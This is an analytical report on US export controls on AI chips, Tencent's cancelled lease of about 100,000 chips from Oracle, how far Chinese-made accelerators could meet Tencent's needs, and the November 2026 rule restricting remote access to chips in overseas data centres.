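BIS has a separate Entity List, which does restrict exports to the companies on it. The January rule requires exporters to confirm that no company on the Entity List and no military user takes part in the sale, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that Baidu, Alibaba and BYD are also on the Pentagon's list. BIS licensed sales to all three. Inquisitr pointed out that the Pentagon added some of the buyers only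 after they had their licences, but Tencent had been on the list for almost a year when the first approvals came.

The listing still lets members of Congress who oppose chip sales say that the government is arming a company its own military considers a threat. Oracle is especially exposed to that criticism because it sells cloud services to the Pentagon.

### The arguments over the controls

American supporters of strict controls argue that computing power is the part of AI that China finds hardest to supply for itself, and that a model trained by a commercial company can also help the army. Tencent's experience supports the claim about computing power. It had money, researchers and hundreds of millions of users, but its executives still said that losing foreign chips would slow training. Until November 2026, however, the US controlled only shipments, and Tencent could rent the same kind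 of chip in nearby countries, so the controls affected where it trained its models more than whether it could train them.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives their business to Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Huang told investors Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Selling the H200 in China could have tested his argument, but the Chinese government had also concluded that American chips would keep its developers dependent, so it kept most of the H200s out.

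China's policy means Tencent has to use weaker chips or look abroad, but it gives Chinese chipmakers large, demanding customers whose orders fund better products. Chinese officials can also point out that foreign supply is unreliable. Within four years, the US allowed and then banned the H800, and restricted and then released the H20. Leasing chips abroad from Oracle carried the same risk, since Oracle was an American company and the US government could restrict the use of its chips wherever they were.

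## How far Chinese chips could meet the need

In 2026 Chinese chips were good enough to run Tencent's models for its users, but Tencent could not have counted on getting enough of them to replace the Oracle lease for training. Matching the raw computing power of 100,000 H200s would have taken about 127,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, between a fifth and a half of the number forecasters expected Huawei to make that year.

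### The chips Tencent could buy

Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese supplier of AI chips in 2026 and will probably remain so in 2027, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Huawei's best-known chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. Huawei planned two more chips for 2026, the 950PR and the 950DT, both built on a newer die. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) describes the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for processing requests, and the 950DT as a chip for training and for generating responses. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory because processing requests depends mainly on arithmetic.

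The next chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026). Its memory figures in the table come from *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (ServerNews, 2026). The other figures are mostly the manufacturers' own. The 16-bit speeds for the 950 and 960 chips are assumed to be half their published 8-bit speeds. The power figures are estimates that include each chip's share of the server's power use.

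| Chip | On sale | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 781 | 128 | 3.2 | 800 | 1.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 500 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 500 | 144 | 4 | 2,000 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 1,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 2,200 | – |
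| Enflame L600 | 2025 | – | 144 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 288 | 8 | 1,800 | 2 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 | 22 | 3,600 | 3 |

The 950 chips do less 16-bit arithmetic than the 910C and, judging by Huawei's figures, also seem to train more slowly. Huawei's new 8,192-chip system has 21 times as many chips as its earlier 384-chip 910C system, but Xu said it trains only 17 times as fast. Each new chip would therefore train about 20% more slowly than a 910C. The 950 chips do have faster links, and the 950DT has faster memory. They also probably cost less to make, since a 910C needs two large dies.

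Xu also compared the 8,192-chip system with one that Nvidia planned for late 2026. Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors but 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia processor would be about 8.5 times as powerful as a Huawei one. Nvidia was then counting each of the two dies in a Rubin chip as a processor, so a whole Rubin chip would do about 17 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a 950DT.

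Tencent is both an investor in Enflame, a Shanghai chip designer, and its main customer. It owned about a fifth of the company before Enflame listed in Shanghai in September 2026, when the shares nearly tripled on their debut, Dina reported. Tencent accounted for about 72% of Enflame's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Enflame's prospectus. That was about 390 million yuan, or 520 million at an annual rate, compared with 9.4 billion yuan a year for the Oracle lease. Enflame would have had to become many times larger to take on a contract of that size.

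Cambricon, a Beijing company, publishes few specifications. Outside estimates put its Siyuan 590 close to Nvidia's A100 from 2020, which does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. ByteDance is a long-standing customer, but Tencent isn't known to be a large one.

Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Tencent competes with Alibaba in cloud computing and would be reluctant to depend on it for chips that Alibaba also needs.

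Tencent designs some of its own chips. DIGITIMES's *Tencent takes dual-track AI chip route with Canghai V2 and domestic partnerships* (2026) describes a strategy of using them for Tencent's own workloads while working more closely with Chinese suppliers. But Tencent introduced the first Canghai in 2021 as a video compression chip, so Canghai V2 is unlikely to replace an H200 for training language models.

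### Matching 100,000 H200s

The number of Chinese chips needed depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits the work. These calculations use peak speeds.

| Chip | Needed to match the arithmetic | Needed to match the memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 127,000 | 150,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 198,000 | 300,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 198,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | 99,000 | 50,000 |

The best Chinese chip for pre-training in 2026 was therefore still the 910C, while the 950DT was better for generating text. The 950DT's advantage is larger if Tencent runs a model with 4-bit numbers. It does about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, roughly as many as the H200 does at 8 bits, and the H200 is no faster at 4 bits. If Oracle was offering B200s, Tencent would have needed about 288,000 910Cs to match the arithmetic speed of 100,000 of them.

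Electricity would not have been a serious obstacle. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system draws 559 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 127,000 910Cs would draw about 185 megawatts, compared with 130 megawatts for the H200s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost around $39 million a year, less than 3% of the Oracle rent. Tencent would also have needed more data-centre space, but it could have built that in China without a licence.

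### Software

Developers have used CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to write software for its chips since 2007. A language model relies on hundreds of small programs, called kernels, that tell the chip how to do each kind of calculation. Two kernels can give the same answer, but one may take twice as long if it doesn't keep the chip's arithmetic units busy while the next data arrives from memory.

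Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN. Huawei promised in 2025 to publish most of CANN's code, and says it had done so by early 2026 (Huawei, 2026). The company also added support for PyTorch, which most researchers use to build models, and for vLLM, which many companies use to serve them. The 950 chips support a programming style closer to the one Nvidia developers know.

These changes help inference more than training. A company can adapt a finished model once, test its output against the Nvidia version, and then serve it for months. Researchers training a new model change it constantly, and every unusual idea may need a new kernel. They also have to tell whether a bad result comes from the idea or from a bug in the software, which is hard even on Nvidia chips, where thousands of other teams have already found most of the bugs.

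Tencent's preference for proven designs makes switching to Huawei's chips easier, because Huawei's engineers have worked hard to support the DeepSeek and Zhipu models that Hy4 resembles.

### Large clusters and failures

Xu told customers that China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time and that Huawei would compensate by connecting more chips. Huawei calls the resulting system a SuperPoD. It links hundreds or thousands of chips so closely that programs can treat them as one computer. The version built with 910C chips holds up to 384 of them.

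This design addresses the time chips spend communicating, which is more than 40% of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster built from ordinary eight-chip servers, according to the September 2026 speech that 杨 reported. Huawei simulated a cluster of the same size built from 4,000-chip SuperPoDs and found that the chips did 2.75 times as much useful arithmetic. But eliminating communication that took 40% of the time would make training only 1.67 times as fast. Communication would have to take at least 64% of the time to explain the whole gain, unless the SuperPoDs also helped in other ways. Because Huawei sells the system and ran the simulation itself, customers should expect a smaller gain.

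Using more chips also means more failures. At the failure rate assumed earlier, 127,000 910Cs would have a failure about every 21 minutes, compared with every 26 minutes for 100,000 H200s. If the Chinese chips failed three times as often, there would be a failure about every seven minutes. Training can continue at that rate if the software swaps in a spare quickly, but not if every failure stops the whole cluster for ten minutes. Neither Huawei nor Tencent publishes failure rates for such clusters.

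The links can fail too. Copper cables are reliable, but they can connect only neighbouring cabinets at the speeds a SuperPoD needs, so Huawei uses thousands of optical connections. Xu acknowledged that ordinary optical links were not reliable enough, but said Huawei had made its own links 100 times more reliable.

### How many chips China could make

China's most advanced chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its best chips. It makes similar patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects, which lower the yield (the share of dies that work).

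Yield has a large effect on output. A silicon wafer holds roughly 80 dies the size of those in a 910C. At a yield of 40%, which the Financial Times reported for Huawei in early 2025, a wafer gives 32 good dies, enough for 16 chips. At 20%, which Bloomberg reported for Cambricon's best chips later that year, it would give enough for eight. The 127,000 910Cs would need about 7,900 wafers at the higher yield and twice as many at the lower one.

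Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 vary widely. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. SemiAnalysis expected much lower output because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips used in nearly every large AI chip. It calculated that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

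| Forecast for 2026 | Chips | H200-equivalents in arithmetic | Share needed to match the Oracle lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, limited by memory | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 197,000–237,000 | 42–51% |
| Bloomberg, 910C plan | 600,000 910Cs | 474,000 | 21% |
| Bloomberg, upper limit, if all dies went into 910Cs | 800,000 910Cs | 632,000 | 16% |

As a rough check on the forecasts, Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 300 of its 910C SuperPoDs by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. If all of them were full, the 700 or so added in between contain about 270,000 chips. That is close to the low forecast, but it leaves out 910Cs in ordinary servers and all Ascend 950 chips, so Huawei's total output was probably higher. Still, Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

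Cambricon would have added less computing power than one might expect from its chip count. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company aimed to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models. If all 500,000 were as fast as an A100, they would match about 158,000 H200s.

Tencent would have had to share all of this with ByteDance, Alibaba, the state telephone companies and many others. If it had received a tenth of 600,000 910Cs, they could have done about as much arithmetic as 47,000 H200s. That would have been enough to run WorkBuddy at average load in November, but would have left little for training.

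Memory was the hardest shortage to fix. The US has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing it in volume. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but doesn't name the memory's manufacturer. The company may be using stockpiled parts or a supplier it wants to protect from sanctions.

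In early December, Huawei asked potential buyers of the 960DT to supply the memory themselves, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Tencent reportedly has a $3 billion memory contract with CXMT, but if CXMT is not making HBM in volume, most of that contract must be for ordinary memory. Despite its impressive specifications, the 960DT will therefore be of little use to Tencent in early 2027 unless someone finds the HBM for it.

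Huawei is working on a substitute. Its researchers plan to present a memory stack in February 2027 with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the latest standard HBM. Each connection can then run at half the speed for the same total bandwidth, so the memory can be less advanced. But Huawei has to bond five layers of silicon precisely, and a design at the conference-paper stage is still far from mass production.

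The new US rule in November made it harder for smaller chip designers to get their chips made. AsiaOne reported that TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese companies and steered those companies towards much older processes. They will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity.

Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of market share, which doesn't show how much of China's demand will be met. Because Nvidia is mostly shut out of China, Chinese chips could reach 90% of sales even if their makers met only half of demand.

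### Training on Chinese chips

Several companies have trained language models on Chinese chips. The most relevant example is Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which was almost as large as Hy4, with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 older Ascend chips in 2025 and reported that the chips reached 30% of their peak speed. If 910Cs also reached 30% and H200s reached 40%, Tencent would need about 169,000 910Cs to match the lease.

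A training run of Hy4's size would be much easier. At 30% of peak speed, about 6,400 910Cs could complete it in three months. Tencent could probably have obtained that many in 2026, and it may already have had them. The five-trillion-parameter model described earlier would take about 104,000 910Cs for its main run alone. Chinese chips could therefore support another Hy4, but they could hardly support a much larger model by 2027.

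Huawei has an unusual advantage with its own chips because its engineers wrote the software and can fix it when a run fails. Outside companies have had mixed results. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips. Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, reported in 2025 that it had trained a 290-billion-parameter language model on cheaper chips, though the model used only about 29 billion parameters per token. It said the results were comparable to those from Nvidia chips.

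DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known failure. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use them for the successor to R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips had stability problems, slower links between chips and weaker software.

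DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei hardware. A good V5 would be the strongest evidence so far that a laboratory outside Huawei can train a leading model on Ascend chips, particularly because DeepSeek's earlier attempt failed. The plan alone is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek may trust the newer chips or may have few other options now that the US has restricted renting chips abroad.

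Alibaba is more confident about its own chips. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in November that the chips could already fully support the training of very large models, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Wu had a reason to praise them, because Alibaba plans to list its chip unit in Hong Kong. Alibaba had also planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that it did not yet have enough chips of its own, or that they were not good enough. Wu expected production to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028.

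The delays after the November rule are stronger evidence of how much Chinese laboratories still relied on foreign chips. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model despite its previous experience with Ascend. Moonshot AI warned that without overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, AsiaOne reported.

### Inference on Chinese chips

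Chinese chips have a much better record for inference. Xu said Huawei Cloud served DeepSeek's models to a fast-growing number of users on 910B and 910C chips in early 2025. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said it expected to cut the price of the larger version once Huawei's 950 SuperPoDs became available in volume. That plan makes sense only if the chips can run the model cheaply. It also shows that DeepSeek didn't yet have enough of them.

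A published test makes it possible to estimate what Tencent would need. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that a 910C running DeepSeek-R1 could read 6,688 tokens a second, or write 1,943. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, more than the 20 billion assumed for the average model in WorkBuddy. If WorkBuddy uses 100 trillion tokens a day, with 18% newly read, 2% written and the rest cached, the calculation is:

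| Work | Tokens per second (millions) | 910Cs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new text | 208 | 31,000 |
| Writing | 23 | 12,000 |
| Total | 231 | 43,000 |

Tencent would need about 86,000 chips at the busiest hour, if the load then is twice the average. Hy4 flash has about a third as many active parameters as R1, so using it might reduce the average need to around 14,000 chips. These figures are probably too low, because Huawei tested fairly short texts under good conditions, while WorkBuddy's long histories take up memory and slow down text generation. Even if it needed twice as many chips, though, Tencent could plausibly have bought enough.

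Huawei put China's total use at about 500 trillion tokens a day in September, according to 杨. By the same estimate, that would take about 215,000 910Cs on average, fewer than the 384,000 needed to fill the 1,000 SuperPoDs Huawei had deployed. The comparison is crude because companies count tokens differently and peak demand is higher, but it suggests that Chinese chips could already handle a large part of the country's inference.

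### What Martin Lau said on 18 November

Two days after the US announced its new rule, analysts asked Tencent's managers how it would affect the company. According to 郑, who gives the fullest account of the answer, Lau said the rule was an obstacle for every Chinese company because it reduced the advanced computing power available to them, whether they rented it abroad or built their own. He said training would suffer and the next version of Hunyuan might take longer, but Chinese suppliers could meet all of Tencent's inference needs because its models were so efficient. Lau expected that in the long run those suppliers would mature and catch up, and all Chinese AI companies would depend on them.

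Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate" but predicted they would speed up the development of Chinese chips, Ganglani reported. Mitchell, the strategy chief, said the cloud business would not suffer because it mainly ran inference, which now took a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. He said those chips were producing far more tokens than Tencent would have imagined a year earlier.

The claim about inference fits the evidence well for Tencent's current products but is less certain for the growth Tencent hopes for. If WorkBuddy's use rose tenfold with no gain in efficiency, it would need about 430,000 910Cs on average, more than the low forecast for Huawei's output in a year. Better models would reduce that number, as Hy4 flash has already done, but Tencent would still be competing for scarce chips.

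Lau's warning about training is also credible, because executives rarely volunteer that their next product may be late, and other Chinese developers reported similar problems. Still, blaming a rule that affected everyone was convenient, since it gives Tencent an explanation if the next Hunyuan disappoints for other reasons. The rule does not set every company back equally, because Alibaba, unlike Tencent, has its own training chips.

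His prediction that Chinese suppliers will catch up is the hardest to test because he gave no date. On paper, the 960DT will roughly match the H200's arithmetic speed in 2027, about three years after the H200 went on sale. By then, Nvidia's customers outside China will be using Rubin chips with four times the 16-bit speed. Chinese chips may become good enough to train the models Tencent wants without ever closing that gap, and he may have meant only that by "mature". But the industry executives and analysts in AsiaOne's report saw no guarantee that the gap would narrow.

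Tencent had several reasons to sound confident. Its capital expenditure had just risen sharply, and investors wanted to know that the equipment would earn money. Officials were pressing it to buy Chinese chips. It also owns part of Enflame, whose value depends on investors believing in Chinese chips. Lau had also said a year earlier that Tencent had enough chips for its own needs, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. Within months Tencent was seeking 100,000 more chips from Oracle.

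Tencent's spending plans better indicate its preferences. Before the new rule, it intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to a source in AsiaOne's report. It was now considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and most of it if it lost access altogether. If half means 15 billion yuan, and a 910C with its share of the server costs 200,000 yuan, Tencent could buy 75,000 chips, which together could do as much arithmetic as about 59,000 H200s. Some of the money might go to Enflame instead.

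The same report said Tencent's total spending would probably fall in 2027, although Mitchell had told investors two weeks earlier that it might stay near its peak. A chip shortage could explain the difference, because Tencent cannot spend the money if suppliers cannot deliver the chips.

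## How renting chips abroad worked, and how the route closed

Until 19 November 2026, US export rules controlled where an AI chip went and which company received it, but generally not who used it over a network. Oracle could therefore install advanced chips in Malaysia and rent them to Tencent, even if the rules barred it from shipping them to Tencent. On 4 November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had dropped the lease. Twelve days later the US government announced a rule requiring a licence for almost every large rental of this kind.

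### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to US export rules, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This was the legal basis for renting chips abroad. An export occurs when hardware or software leaves the country, or when someone abroad downloads the software. A foreign customer who sends work to a machine and gets the results back receives neither hardware nor software.

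Oracle could legally send chips to its own data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia without a licence. BIS required licences for advanced chips going to China and a list of other countries, and for companies headquartered there, wherever they operated. Those four South-East Asian countries were not on the list, and Oracle is American. In January 2025 the Biden administration had written a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce it.

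The most dangerous uses were an exception. In May 2025, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use their chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list would have given Oracle's lawyers a reason to ask about such uses, though it did not prove any.

Many members of Congress evidently thought the law had a gap. In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026). BIS seems to have become less sure that all the earlier rentals were legal. In its November rule, it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies, according to the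 law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Oracle lease was lawful on the usual reading of the rules, but no court has tested that reading.

### How a lease works

In a lease like Oracle's, the supplier buys and keeps ownership of the chips but often does not own the building. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) found that 84% of South-East Asia's data centres are colocation sites, where one company owns the building and rents space to others. A single lease can therefore involve a landlord, a cloud company that owns the chips, and a customer in China.

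The customer's engineers log in from their home country. To train a model, they first copy the training text to storage near the chips. The 40 trillion tokens assumed earlier for Hy4 would take up about 160 terabytes at four bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in a day and a half. The engineers then start the training program, which regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters. A finished Hy4 is only 1.54 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so Tencent could download it over the same connection in about 20 minutes and run it on chips in China.

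US rules did not stop the model's export either. The AI Diffusion Rule included controls on some models' parameters, but BIS never enforced them and removed them in November. In any case, Tencent publishes Hy4's parameters.

Oracle would have controlled the machines, the power and Tencent's account, while Tencent would have controlled the software, the data and the finished model. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and how much data moves in and out. But it usually cannot tell whether the chips are training a language model or doing some other heavy calculation unless it inspects the customer's software, which few customers would allow.

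Oracle could also have cut off Tencent's access at any time. Tencent would have kept the models it had already downloaded but lost the computing power. To finish a training run already under way, it would have needed another data center with enough similar chips.

### Other Chinese companies' leases

Tencent was following an established practice. The table lists Tencent's leases, ByteDance's leases with Nscale, and three suppliers that *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) names in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

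| Chinese customer | Supplier | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle | About 100,000 chips in South-East Asia for $7 billion, cancelled |
| Tencent | Datasection | A large part of about 15,000 B200s, for a little over $1.2 billion |
| ByteDance | Nscale | Nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales |
| ByteDance | Bridge Data Centres | One of the clients at its Malaysian sites |
| ByteDance | Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore | A source of its business; size unknown |
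| Alibaba | Digital Halo | One of the customers of its Malaysian data centre |

Bridge and Digital Halo run data centres, so another company may own the chips inside them. ByteDance's plans were probably the largest. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion to ByteDance, 64% of a loan reportedly meant for data centres in South-East Asia. That makes the whole loan almost $30 billion, about four times the value of Tencent's lease.

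Nobody publishes how much of the region's data centre capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, many of which have no advanced AI chips.

Garcia Herrero cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad supply 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could have supplied 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented power, or roughly 15% of China's total, comes from South-East Asia. Rented chips probably supply a larger share of the computing power used for training, because the chips abroad are newer and Chinese data rules keep much of the inference at home.

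### How Oracle withdrew

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Oracle cancelled the deal after US officials approached the company with concerns about it. In its summary, Reuters does not name the officials or specify their concerns. It also mentions the visits by Guangdong officials, but attributes Oracle's decision to the American pressure.

No published rule required Oracle to withdraw, but it had good reasons to comply. A rule on remote access was already on its way. Shortly before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it, and a cloud company of Oracle's size would have known that a rule was likely. Oracle also sells to the US government and depends on it for other export licences.

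Nvidia was under similar pressure. The day before the cancellation became public, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their capacity, as Stan noted. Tencent's 100,000 chips were far below 49% of Oracle's total. The limit would have been a bigger problem for a company like Nscale, if ByteDance still used as much of Nscale's capacity as the 2025 sales suggest.

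Oracle may not have lost much money. Tencent's price was well below the standard rate, so Oracle could probably rent the same chips to someone else for more, at least for the first few years. But it lost a customer with a five-year commitment when its shares had roughly halved over the previous year and investors were worried about how it would pay for its data centres.

It is unclear what happened to the upfront payment of about $2.1 billion. Tencent had probably paid at least part of it by June. Oracle would normally have to refund payments for computing time it never supplied, but the contract may have treated a cancellation under government pressure differently. Tencent's latest accounts end on 30 September, too early to show a refund. A full refund by the end of December would add about 14 billion yuan to Tencent's fourth-quarter cash flow, but it might still be hard to identify because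 Tencent doesn't list its prepayments by supplier.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the government's vocabulary.

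The main part of the rule now requires a company to get a licence to export an advanced chip, or to pass one on abroad, if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau, so a Singapore subsidiary of Tencent counts. The rule treats companies from other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way.

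The licence is still for the chip, and the rental matters because it is what the chip will be used for. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export, so the rule is easier to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows those opinions without overturning them.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Oracle could not have avoided the limit by splitting Tencent's chips among several buildings connected by fast cables.

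The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its operator or owner needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already doing so on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If they miss that deadline, they face "future export restrictions", which could mean they get no more American chips. An operator that is still expanding would take that threat more seriously than one that already has all the chips it needs.

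BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos in a feed, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. This helps ByteDance, which chooses videos for TikTok's users around the world. It does little for Tencent, whose advertising and recommendation systems mostly serve people in China and need to run close to them. Operators will also find the exemption hard to check, since a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos one day and train a language model the next.

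Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted from their declared destination. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also tightens the checks on chips that foundries make for Chinese designers, which is why TSMC suspended some of those designers' orders.

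### Why the American exemption would not have saved the lease

Oracle is headquartered in the US, so it still doesn't need a licence under the five-country requirement to send chips to its own data centres in Malaysia. But the exemption covers only that requirement, so Oracle does need a licence if the chips are for Tencent, wherever the data centre is. The table assumes that each data centre has more than 12 million TPP of advanced chips.

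| Data centre and customer | Licence needed because of the country? | Licence needed because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle in Malaysia, serving American companies | No, with reports | No |
| Oracle in Malaysia, serving Tencent | No, with reports | Yes |
| Oracle in Japan, serving Tencent | No | Yes |
| A Singaporean company in Malaysia, serving local companies | Yes | No |
| A Singaporean company in Malaysia, serving Tencent | Yes | Yes |

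If Oracle had kept the contract, on 19 November it could have continued providing any chips already working for Tencent while it applied for a licence, provided they exceeded the limit before the rule appeared. It would have needed a licence before shipping any more. The five-year contract for 100,000 chips would then have depended on a decision by the government that had just objected to it.

The rule covers exports and foreign data centres, so it appears not to apply to renting chips inside the US. Tencent is unlikely to have seen this as a solution, because the US government could stop such a lease just as easily and American data centres had plenty of other customers.

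### How low the limit is

TPP makes the limit easy to convert into chips. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) rounds this to 750 and calls it almost useless for AI models that train on clusters of 10,000 chips. The Oracle lease would have exceeded the limit about 130 times over:

100,000 × 15,800 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 132

On the assumptions used for Hy4, one training run on 760 H200s would take about 15 months. The same chips could serve roughly 190,000 of WorkBuddy's more than 10 million users a day. They would draw about one megawatt, while large AI data centres draw hundreds.

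The newest chips allow even less training within the limit because their high TPP comes partly from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for inference than for training.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Combined 16-bit speed, in H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 | 760 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | 200 | 450 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 or more | 85 at most | 340 at most |

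To rent 100,000 H200s without a licence, Tencent would have to spread them over 132 data centres with no links between them. It could use them for small experiments or for serving foreign users, but not for training a large model. BIS evidently meant to let ordinary cloud customers rent chips without a licence, but few others.

### Early effects

Banks reacted within days. By 25 November, lenders had slowed or paused financing for data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Faisal's summary of a Bloomberg report. Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, further checks or a lack of lenders.

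| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Some lenders held off to make further checks |
| Aolani | $480 million | Several banks were reconsidering |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank decided not to take part |

The fourth loan must be about $350 million. Bridge accounts for most of the total, so the total reflects one company's plans more than the region as a whole. Nobody had reported a cancelled loan by then, but Citigroup and JPMorgan had added a clause to Bridge's loan. It makes Bridge responsible for obeying US export controls and could let the banks declare a default if it fails to. Bankers in Singapore expected loans for AI chips in the region to be delayed by six to twelve months.

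Lenders care who a data centre's customers are because rent repays the loan. A data centre built for ByteDance may stand half empty if its supplier cannot get a licence, and replacing a tenant of that size takes time. Demand from such tenants had driven lending to data-centre companies across Asia and the Pacific from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion.

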